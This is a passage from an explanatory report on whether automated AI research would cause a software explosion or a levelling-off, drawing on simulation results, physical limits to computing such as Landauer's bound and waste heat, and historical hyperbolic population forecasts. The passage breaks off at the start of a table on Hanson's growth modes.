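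Eth and Davidson reached a similar but less precise conclusion. They put *r* at around 1 to 4 under current conditions and at about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stopped growing. Both ranges for fixed hardware include values above and below 1. In the simulation, *r* has about a 60% chance of being above 1, so slightly more than half of the runs accelerate at first.

### Would a shortage of computing stop progress?

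The most serious dispute about *r* is over how much progress depends on computing power for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and all the measurements above come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly. If new hardware made the measured progress possible, a huge artificial workforce with a fixed number of chips might have plenty of ideas but no way to test them.

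Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power an experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run many more tests of that size. They add that small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They also argue that artificial researchers could check experiments for errors in advance, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing, such as better prompts.

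These replies are plausible for many kinds of research, but they are weaker for ideas that work only at the largest scale. The largest experiments will not need less computing power if researchers always want the next one to be as large as the hardware allows. Forethought points out that in the past, too, the largest training runs grew along with computing power, so companies could not run more experiments at that scale than before. On that view, past software progress depended less on growing hardware than the objection assumes.

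On this dispute, the model assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing computing. With the median settings, a company with half as much computing needs twice as much effective labour to do the same amount of research. If some experiments need a minimum amount of computing that no amount of thought can reduce, this assumption fails, and most of the 900-fold increase in labour would be wasted. Eth and Davidson consider it an open question whether past advances, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, depended on growing hardware. Until someone settles it, estimates of *r* for fixed hardware are informed guesses.

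Training could also slow the loop by keeping the time between generations long. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain would let them cut training time to a third and still train a system with ten times as much effective compute. Eth and Davidson think training runs could eventually approach zero length, but Ord thinks there is very probably a minimum generation time.

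When Forethought adds a version of this trade-off to the simulation, the results hardly change. But the added rule lets training time halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, so it does not test the minimum Ord has in mind.

### How much better software could become

A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so there is a best one. This proves that there is a limit to how much software can improve on given hardware, but it doesn't show how high that limit is.

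Forethought estimates the ceiling in two stages, starting with human learning. If the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, it performs around 10^24 in 30 years of life, or about 10^9 seconds. Forethought assumes that training the first AI systems able to do all AI research will take about 10^28 operations, which makes human learning roughly 10,000 times more efficient. Because both numbers are uncertain, the gap could be from two to six orders of magnitude.

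The comparison gives a reason to expect that software progress will not level off as soon as machines match human researchers, because the brain shows that more efficient learning is possible. The strength of this argument depends on how much computing the first such systems need. If they needed only 10^25 operations, the gap between them and the brain would be a factor of ten.

The second stage concerns how far human learning is from the best possible learning. Forethought lists several possible gains:

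- **More experience.** The brain has so many connections that one lifetime trains it very little by the standards of artificial networks. A naive calculation, based on DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide computing between the size of a network and the amount of training data, gives a possible gain of about 4.5 orders of magnitude.
- **Better data.** People spend much of their lives on things that are irrelevant to their work, and an AI system could study well-chosen material. Forethought puts the gain from better data quality alone at 3 to 300 times.
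- **More study time.** A machine can study for 24 hours a day, compared with perhaps eight hours of focused study for a person.
- **A better learning algorithm.** For fundamental improvements beyond the brain's methods, Forethought guesses a gain of 3 to 30 times.

The low estimates for the full list add up to 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ones to 14. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10, partly because some gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first stage gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this corresponds to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace.

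Such gains would be far larger than any recorded for AI software. Epoch found that the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. But other technologies have improved much more. The cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

Critics have also objected that the range is too narrow. No known law of physics limits the gain from a better learning algorithm to 30-fold or the gain from better data to 300-fold, and either could be a thousand times larger for all anyone knows. The figures are largely guesses by knowledgeable people, and using them in a formal model can make them seem more certain than they are.

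Davidson largely accepted this criticism. He agreed that the uncertainty about the ceiling is much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But he maintained that the exercise provides some evidence, because it could have found a much smaller gap between AI and human learning, or no promising way to improve on the brain, and either result would have lowered the estimate. His argument supports the claim that the ceiling is probably several orders of magnitude up, but it gives much less support to the upper figure of 16, because such a list would miss large unknown gains.

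### One run at the median values

With the median inputs to the pseudocode, *r* starts at 1.2 and *p* is 0.3. Software had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days.

The median ceiling of 11 years of progress is 88 software doublings above the starting level, at eight doublings per year. This rate follows from the paper's assumptions that software doubles four times a year and supplies only half of all progress. A footnote in the paper instead converts each year to four doublings, which would put the median ceiling at 44 doublings and the highest at 64. The published results cannot have used that conversion, because 64 doublings equal only eight years of overall progress, and some runs fit ten years of progress into one.

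| Doublings completed | Months since the start | *r* | Length of the next doubling | Years of overall progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.06 | 8.9 days | 1.3 |
| 15 | 4.7 | just under 1 | 8.6 days | 1.9 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 0.93 | 8.9 days | 2.5 |
| 30 | 9.4 | 0.79 | 12 days | 3.8 |
| 40 | 15 | 0.65 | 27 days | 5.0 |
| 50 | 32 | 0.52 | 113 days | 6.3 |
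| 60 | 163 | 0.38 | 3.8 years | 7.5 |

Software improvement speeds up for the first 15 doublings, then slows. This turning point comes less than five months into the run, about a sixth of the way to the ceiling. At its fastest, software improves only a third faster than on the first day. Most of the extra speed comes from the initial eightfold jump rather than from the feedback.

The first year contains 35 complete doublings, or about 4.4 years of progress. After almost two and a half years, a doubling takes three months again, as it did when humans did the research. The sixtieth doubling ends more than 13 years after the start. The last doubling before the ceiling would take over 10^17 years, so software on fixed hardware would in practice level off far below its ceiling. In this run, the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude above the starting level, but software would in practice level off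 at roughly seven or eight.

With the footnote's 44 doublings, progress would accelerate for the first eight, and the first year would contain about 3.2 years of progress. Under the simulation's rule, the share of the climb completed before progress starts to slow is 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the starting value, however high the ceiling is. Progress would accelerate for 60% of the climb if *r* started at 2.5, and for 72% if it started at 3.6.

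### The range of outcomes

None of the inputs is known precisely, so Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from the four ranges. The table shows how often the runs produced a given amount of overall progress in a short period.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

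Three years of progress corresponds to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. It took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and the simulated progress would start from systems that can already do all AI research. Ten years of progress in one year requires a distant ceiling and an *r* that stays favourable for most of the way there. Thirty years in one year would need about 30 orders of magnitude of further improvement, far beyond the assumed range, or a completely new approach to AI that the model does not cover.

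These percentages apply only if full automation happens, computing power then stays fixed, and nobody slows the process down. They also depend on how the simulation represents the years before full automation. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually over five years, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises from 17% to 32%. Forethought's explanation is that the variant starts earlier, when fewer easy improvements have been made, so it uses higher values for *r* and for the distance to the ceiling.

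The researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. The simulation can produce nearly that result. Running the pseudocode with *r* at the bottom of its range and the other inputs at their medians gives almost eight doublings in the first year, equal to about one year of progress at the recent pace. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and by the end of the year software is improving more slowly than it did under human researchers. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly returns diminish, and Erdil and Barnett could be right even if the ceiling were very far away.

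A higher ceiling mostly affects the chance of extreme outcomes. In response to critics, Davidson raised the ceiling on gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude and reran the simulation. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of at least ten years rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months went from almost nothing to about 10%. Being confident that progress would stop after ten or 15 years' worth therefore requires much more knowledge of the ceiling than being confident that progress would at least triple for a year.

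Like the logistic curve, the simulation has a built-in ceiling, so it cannot show whether software levels off. It does show how the estimated inputs combine. With the median values, software improves very quickly for a year or two and then slows for a long time, having gained several orders of magnitude. This is close to early levelling-off, one of the three possible answers, but it applies only to software on fixed hardware. More computers would still add effective compute, and larger machines might make new kinds of software possible.

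### Signs of levelling-off in progress data

If AI companies automate their research, observers won't be able to tell from a sudden increase in speed whether progress is about to take off or level off, because a large new workforce makes research faster even if *r* is below 1. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* covers the case in which automation speeds up AI progress without a software explosion, while computing power keeps growing at a constant exponential rate.

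Eth and Davidson give an example with an *r* of 0.7, in which software doubles in the first month after automation and the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year, which they compare to the current annual improvement of the best AI systems from all sources. People following the rapid advances that year could easily miss the steady decline in the rate of improvement. The lengths of successive doublings would be more useful evidence, preferably with computing power held constant or its contribution subtracted from the total. Even then, as Ord argued, a finite record cannot rule out later changes in the trend.

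Benchmarks can mislead in the opposite direction. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so its score cannot rise above 100%. Once AI systems answer nearly all the questions correctly, scores level off whether or not the systems' ability is still growing. If one system scores 98% on a mathematics test and its successor scores 99%, the scores don't show whether the successor is slightly better or vastly better. Some questions may also be faulty, so even a perfect system would score below 100%.

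When scores on a benchmark stop rising, a harder test of the same ability can show whether the benchmark is full or the ability has reached a plateau. If the newer system solves 60% of the harder problems and the older one solves 10%, the ability is still growing and the first benchmark is full. In a real plateau, scores would stay flat on a test that still had many solvable but unsolved problems, through several generations of systems and despite large increases in effective compute. Even this would show a plateau only for that ability under current methods.

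Measurements of efficiency have a related weakness. Researchers usually choose an old level of performance and record how little computing a new system needs to reach it. That amount must eventually stop falling, because some tasks need a minimum amount of computing however good the software is. For example, no program will give a pocket calculator the abilities of a leading scientist. If the computing needed to match GPT-2 levelled off, that would show a limit on how small such a system can be, but not how capable a system with much more computing could become.

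Forethought's estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is for this second kind of limit, which is how much ability developers can get from a fixed amount of training. Davidson has said he knows of no data on it but has suggested a way to collect some. Developers could use the computing budget that trained GPT-2 or GPT-3 to train the best model that current methods allow, then estimate how much computing the original methods would have needed to match it.

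If researchers repeated this every year, they would directly track how fast software improves at a fixed scale. Combined with data on research effort, these measurements would also give a better estimate of *r*, without relying on a figure from image recognition and a series of adjustments. Eth and Davidson propose that AI companies continuously measure their own software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders, because the relevant advances would happen inside companies before anyone else could observe them.

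## Physical limits on computing within one solar system

Once software levels off on a fixed stock of chips, developers can still design better chips and build more of them. Davidson and colleagues treat these as two feedback loops in addition to the software loop. In the chip-design loop, AI systems take over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which makes them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The better chips then run more or better AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to running the factories, so chips increase in number as well as quality.

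The hardware loops are slower than the software loop. Training a new AI system takes about three months, but fitting new technology into factories and making a stock of chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Returns may diminish less in the hardware loops, though. Davidson and colleagues give very rough odds that each loop, once automated, would make progress accelerate: 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. Production has the best odds because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories, even without new inventions. In one of their scenarios, software improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and growth later speeds up again as the hardware loops drive it. AI progress could therefore pick up again after software plateaus, unless hardware has also reached its limits.

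### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. The argument has four steps:

- A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one.
- The entropy of a system with *W* equally likely states is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin). Erasure therefore lowers the bit's entropy by *k* ln 2.
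- Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2.
- Releasing an amount of heat *Q* at absolute temperature *T* raises the entropy of the surroundings by *Q*/*T*. The heat must therefore be at least *kT* ln 2.

At room temperature (300 kelvin), this comes to 2.87 × 10^−21 joules per bit. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) gives the same value. One joule, about the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

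Converting this to operations per joule requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about 10 bits for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Each operation turns two such numbers into one, which erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. On this assumption, the limit is about 3.5 × 10^19 operations per joule. Takahashi's range for 8-bit numbers is 8 to 24 bits, and erasing 24 bits would lower the limit to 1.5 × 10^19.

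Forethought estimates that chips in early 2025 performed around 10^13 operations per joule. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that the efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, the best chips of late 2026 would perform about 1.5 × 10^13 operations per joule. This is an extrapolation, but a twofold error would hardly matter next to a gap of more than six orders of magnitude.

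| | 8-bit operations per joule | Distance below Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H100 chip | 6 × 10^12 | 6.8 orders of magnitude |
| Best chips of late 2026 (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10^13 | 6.4 |
| Best possible chip of the present type | 1.2 × 10^15 | 4.5 |
| Landauer's limit, with 10 bits erased per operation | 3.5 × 10^19 | 0 |

The H100 figure and the third line come from Ho and colleagues, converted to 8-bit numbers using their assumption that energy use rises with the square of the number of bits. They estimated how energy-efficient CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all processors, can become. Their central estimate is about 200 times as efficient as the H100, uncertain by a factor of about 5 either way. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, CMOS would reach that central estimate in the mid-2040s.

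CMOS chips cannot get close to Landauer's limit for several reasons. A switch that stored only *kT* ln 2 of energy would flip at random because of heat, so reliable storage takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. The chip loses nearly all of that energy whenever the switch changes. Even a 4-bit operation involves 30 to 3,000 switches, and each one has to charge a wire. Moving data takes even more energy. Fetching a single bit from external memory takes about 5 × 10^−12 joules, over 30 times as much as a 16-bit operation and almost two billion times Landauer's limit.

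Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 chip cost about a tenth as much as the chip itself. But as chips get cheaper, energy prices will increasingly determine how much computing anyone can buy.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from it.

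A Toffoli gate does the same job without losing information. It passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again turns it back to 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can perform any calculation using reversible steps like this one. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer and then runs backwards until its working memory is blank again. Since it never erases anything, Landauer's limit doesn't apply.

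The first drawback is lower speed. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) uses a standard result for slow processes, in which the energy lost per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. A device that runs at a tenth of the speed loses a tenth as much energy per step and takes a tenth as many steps per second, so it draws a hundredth of the power. The same power supply can run 100 such devices, which together do ten times as much computing as the original. With the same power supply, each tenfold gain in efficiency therefore requires 100 times as much hardware, and any calculation that cannot be split into parallel parts takes ten times as long.

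Engineers already face this trade-off between speed and energy in adiabatic circuits, which recover energy by changing voltages gradually. *RENESIS* (2026) describes the exchange as roughly one for one and recommends such circuits for highly repetitive work. When these circuits erase a bit, they lose the full switching energy, far more than Landauer's minimum.

Reversible computing also takes memory. Thumann and Soloveichik divide a long calculation into stretches and save a checkpoint after each one. A machine with room for *S* checkpoints can finish without erasing anything only if the calculation has at most 2^(*S*−1) stretches, which is 128 for eight checkpoints. In a much longer calculation, it has to erase at least one checkpoint every 2^(*S*−2) stretches, which is every 64 for eight checkpoints. However slowly it runs, this machine uses at least 1/64 of the Landauer limit for erasing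 every checkpoint. Room for one more checkpoint halves this minimum, but the machine also has to repeat much of its work. In Bennett's scheme, completing 64 stretches takes 729 moves, each of which runs one stretch forward or backward. If each move is fast and therefore wastes energy, erasing checkpoints can use less energy overall.

Errors also set a minimum on energy use. When heat flips a bit, the machine has to detect and remove the error, which dissipates at least *kT* ln 2 of energy. If one operation in a million goes wrong, and each error requires erasing one bit, the minimum is a millionth of what it would be if every operation erased a bit. With reversible computing, the maximum number of operations per joule therefore depends on speed, memory and error rates, and nobody knows how far engineers could raise it.

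Some designs come close to Landauer's limit in theory. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) describes superconducting circuits that would lose about seven times the limit across all devices on a chip. Such circuits typically work at about 4 kelvin, where the limit, *kT* ln 2, is 75 times smaller than at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a warm room. This cancels the gain, so a computer benefits from a low temperature only if its surroundings are cold too.

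### Limits that hold for any computer

According to quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs a time of at least *h*/4*E* to change into a clearly different state, where *h* is Planck's constant. It can therefore perform at most 4*E*/*h* operations per second. Here *E* is the energy the computer contains, not the energy it uses up.

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy (*E* = *mc*²), it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, usually given as *mc*²/*h*, or 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd reports that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's bound rests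 on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin.

A computer's memory is limited by the number of distinct states it can be in. Lloyd estimated the limit for a one-kilogram computer by treating it as pure radiation at almost 600 million kelvin, which gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits. A more general bound by Jacob Bekenstein depends only on energy and radius, and it allows about 1.6 × 10^42 bits for a sphere of the same mass and volume. Only a black hole reaches this bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes.

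Lloyd's main figures are correct when recalculated from the constants he lists, but several details are not:

- The time light takes to cross the laptop is about 10^−9 seconds. A figure caption has 10^9.
- His figure for the bits that heat can carry away per square metre is six times too high, and he takes the area of one face of a cube for the whole surface. The two errors cancel, so the totals he derives are right.
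- Reading 10^23 bits at 10^12 bits per second takes about 3,200 years. He writes 10,000 for reading and writing.
- Reaching the limit from the laptops of 2000 would take about 270 years at one doubling every two years. He rounds this to 250.

No known physical law forbids the ultimate laptop, but even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would release 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd also considers ordinary matter that stores one bit in each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, one kilogram would need over a million times as much power as humanity uses. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers Lloyd's bound by three orders of magnitude for parallel computing and nine for serial computing, but even these reduced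 limits are far out of reach. Within the solar system, energy supply and heat removal would stop the growth of computing long before it reached the maximum speed at which matter can compute.

The speed of light also limits how quickly a large machine can respond. A signal needs at least 2*R*/*c* seconds to cross a computer of radius *R*. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100. It takes 42 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth, and nearly 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. A ring of computers as wide as the Earth's orbit could perform an enormous number of operations per second, but any decision that used information from both sides would take at least as long as that crossing. Takahashi concludes that adding distant computers cannot improve an agent's response time indefinitely, because only the nearby ones can contribute before a deadline. Total computing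 could keep growing long after the response time of the whole system had stopped improving.

### The 23 and 32 orders of magnitude

Forethought's estimate adds up the orders of magnitude available from software, chip efficiency and energy supply.

| Source of growth | Calculation | Before rounding | Forethought's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Midpoint of a range from 9 to 15 | 12 | 12 |
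| Chip design | From 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 operations per joule | 6.5 | 6 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold, energy supply 3,000-fold | 5.5 | 5 |
| **Total on Earth** | | **24** | **23** |
| Chip production with the Sun's whole output | Energy supply grows another billionfold | 9 | 9 |
| **Total in the solar system** | | **33** | **32** |

The software figure is one higher than the median in Forethought's simulation because it assumes that the first AI systems able to do all AI research need ten times as much training. The chip figure stops at Landauer's limit and excludes gains from reversible computing. AI chips used about 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote, so a hundredfold increase would raise their share to about 10 to 30%.

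*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives a more recent figure for current energy use, 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). The Earth intercepts about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight a year, or 8,650 times as much, so Forethought's 3,000-fold increase means capturing about a third of that sunlight. This is physically possible but would take up much of the planet's surface, including the oceans. The Sun emits 1.2 × 10^16 exajoules a year, 6.4 billion times the amount captured. The last step, from capturing a third of the Earth's sunlight to capturing the Sun's full output, is therefore 9.8 orders of magnitude, not 9.

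With this correction and the efficiency extrapolated for late 2026, the totals rise to about 24 and 34. The increase matters little, since the software figure alone could be off by three in either direction. Landauer's limit and the Sun's output are well established, but more than a third of the total of 32 comes from a rough guess about software.

### How long the growth could last

If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, room for 23 orders of magnitude of growth would last 23 years, and room for 32 would last 32 years. The table shows other rates.

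| Growth of effective compute | 23 orders of magnitude | 32 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every day | 76 days | 106 days |
| Tenfold a year | 23 years | 32 years |
| Doubles every year | 76 years | 106 years |
| Doubles every two years | 153 years | 213 years |
| 15% a year | 379 years | 527 years |
| 3% a year | about 1,800 years | about 2,500 years |

Davidson and colleagues consider daily doubling conceivable. For hardware, they cite fruit flies, which can double in number, brains included, within days. They add that factories for general-purpose chips might not be able to copy themselves that fast, but that evolution probably did not find the fastest possible design.

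Using a single growth rate for the total is a simplification, because energy supply has grown much more slowly than effective compute. Between 1964 and 2024, world energy use grew by about 2.1% a year. At that pace, it would take about 1,400 years to match the Sun's output. Using the Sun's full output within decades would require industry to grow faster than it ever has.

*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* argues that the time a solar panel takes to generate the energy used to make it limits how fast an economy powered by panels can grow. If this takes one year, capacity could grow at most 2.7-fold a year, even with all the energy going into new panels. Going from current energy use to the Sun's whole output would then take at least 31 years. If it takes one month, the same growth would take at least two and a half years.

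This payback time acts much like the minimum generation time in Ord's models. It depends on how much material a panel needs and how much energy each kilogram takes to make. Better technology can reduce both only so far. The argument does not cover atomically precise manufacturing, which might lower the minimum.

### Waste heat on Earth

Almost all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. To radiate more, the Earth has to become warmer. Nachtrieb and Smith define the "Kelvin limit" as the energy use at which waste heat would bring the surface to the boiling point of water. They estimate this limit at about 22,000 times current use, and energy use growing 15% a year would reach it in 67 years.

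That calculation needs two corrections. First, it starts from a temperature of about 255 kelvin, which the Earth would have without its greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of about 288 kelvin, and leaving the greenhouse effect unchanged, lowers the limit to about 11,000 times current use and brings the date forward by about five years. Second, Nachtrieb and Smith apply the 15% growth rate to all human energy use, but it is the rate for data centres, which consume only about 1.5% of the world's electricity. If only data centres grew at 15%, reaching the limit would take at least 28 years longer.

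*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post on the paper, points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before it was hot enough to boil water. By the same method, about 250 times current energy use, or 2.4 orders of magnitude more, would be enough to warm the Earth by 3 °C. The deuterium in the oceans could supply fusion reactors at that level for nearly 100 million years, so fuel would not be the limit.

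Solar power adds less heat than fusion because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, but dark panels absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. If the Earth absorbed all the sunlight that reaches it, instead of 70%, the same simple model would give about 27 °C of warming. Forethought's five orders of magnitude on Earth are therefore hard to reconcile with a habitable planet, and computing might have to move into space well before reaching that level. The total for the solar system is less affected, because computers in space can radiate their heat away without warming the Earth.

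Heat also limits individual chips. In a comment on the blog post, Matt Klusas cites a 2003 calculation by Zhirnov and colleagues that switches packed as densely as possible would release 5 to 10 megawatts of heat per square centimetre, roughly a thousand times as much as the surface of the Sun. Designers have to either spread the switches out, which makes wires and delays longer, or run them more slowly.

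### How much ability computing buys

Physical limits apply to operations, bits and joules, and no law of physics relates these to ability. Davidson and colleagues estimate the relationship by extrapolating from recent AI systems. If the recent relationship between computing and ability holds, software would add roughly four more jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, chip design roughly two, and chip production two to five. But that relationship comes from a few generations of language models, and using it here means extending it over more than 20 orders of magnitude.

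Takahashi points out that in many problems, the computing required grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so more computing brings only logarithmic gains. If each additional variable doubles the work in a planning problem, 10^32 times as much computing lets a planner handle only 106 more variables, for example 206 instead of 100. Tasks made up of many independent parts, such as testing candidate drugs in a simulation, benefit much more, because 10^32 times as much computing can handle 10^32 times as many parts.

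Research may also have to wait for physical experiments. Improving the hardware means testing new materials and devices, and each test takes as long as the process it examines. Takahashi expects simulation to help little in the search for unknown properties of matter, because calculating what every particle does generally takes longer than letting the process run.

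## What long historical trends show

Physical limits leave room for many more orders of magnitude of growth, but they don't show whether that growth will happen. Several writers have tried to answer this by extending patterns in the long record of population and technology. The best-known attempt produced a date that has already passed.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the cybernetics expert Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years:

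*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), the denominator goes to zero and the population goes to infinity. With an exponent of exactly 1, the curve would be a hyperbola, and the population would double each time the remaining time halved. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years and the one after that about 17.

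Yakovenko points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date had a margin of error of ±5.5 years. The reasoning behind the curve was serious, however. Crowding slows growth in most species, but people can communicate and cooperate, so von Foerster and his students assumed that a larger population would support itself better and grow at a higher percentage rate. Their exponent makes annual growth roughly proportional to the square of the population, far above the borderline for singular growth.

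The fit has three adjustable numbers (the constant, the date and the exponent), and its typical error on the 24 estimates was about 7%. The table compares the formula with other estimates. The two earliest estimates come from Bostrom, those for 1693 and 2023 come from Yakovenko, and the last is from *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovenian news article.

| Date | Population by the formula | Estimated population |
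|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years ago | 20 million | 5 million |
| Year 1 | 95 million | 200 million |
| 1693 | 0.57 billion | 0.58 billion |
| Mid-2023 | 54 billion | 8.06 billion |
| 2026 (formula for 1 January) | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula fits the centuries before 1960 well but the distant past badly. Demographers attacked it at once. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes one of them, Harold Dorn, who expected events to refute the forecast in record time.

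### How the forecast failed

Dorn was wrong about the speed. In a recent essay, the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall writes that the hyperbola did better in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low. Umpleby's bibliography lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But the historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says it began to fall behind around 1993.

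Other writers date the departure anywhere from the 1970s to after 2000. Much of the disagreement disappears if population size is separated from growth rate. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports that growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, when the formula implied only about 1.6%. The population therefore rose above the formula's figure, and slower growth did not bring it back until the 1990s. The change showed up in the total about 30 years later than in the growth rate. *Hominid evolution* (2010) still found no clear deviation from the curve, and moved the date at which the formula reaches infinity to about 2040.

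Von Foerster's predicted date passed without incident, as UA.News reported in *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The United Nations projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Demographers had objected, without needing any data, that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, so it could never reach infinity. Ord makes the same argument about generation time. The argument did not show when growth would slow, and growth slowed long before doubling times came near nine months, because people chose to have fewer children.

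### One curve or several?

Yakovenko tests for hyperbolic growth by plotting 1/*N*, where *N* is the population. Hyperbolic growth appears on this plot as a straight line sloping down to zero, and the population would become infinite at the date when the line reaches zero. He finds that the line suddenly becomes about four times as steep around 1693, which he attributes to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. After 2000, the points bend away from the line and stay above zero.

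*Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) describes the whole period as hyperbolic and warns that a hyperbola is easily mistaken for a slow phase followed by a fast one. This warning applies to ordinary graphs, but less to Yakovenko's, where a single hyperbola would have a single slope. His result still depends on rough population estimates for the centuries before 1700.

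If he is right about the break, the predicted date of infinite population depends on which years are used. His curve for the years before 1700 goes to infinity in 3130, while his curve for 1700 to 2000 does so in 2030. Someone extrapolating in 1700 would therefore have predicted a date 1,100 years later than the second curve does. Von Foerster and his students had claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years from the population evidence available to her. Extrapolation can also predict growth too early. In Birchenall's example, an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the beginnings of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

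Even the recent data do not fix the date, because changing the exponent can compensate for changing the date. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whose work Yakovenko reviews, fitted data up to 2000 with curves that reach infinity in 2030, 2040 or 2050, using exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a date near 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

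### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson interprets the history of world product, the total output of humanity, as a series of exponential stages, which he calls growth modes. The estimates he uses go back two million years, and a sum of four exponentials fits them well. So does a combination of three modes (hunting, farming and industry), in which farming largely replaced hunting, while industry worked alongside farming and so took over more smoothly.

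The doubling times in the table come from Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, except for the last row, which is calculated by applying the two past speed-ups to the present doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
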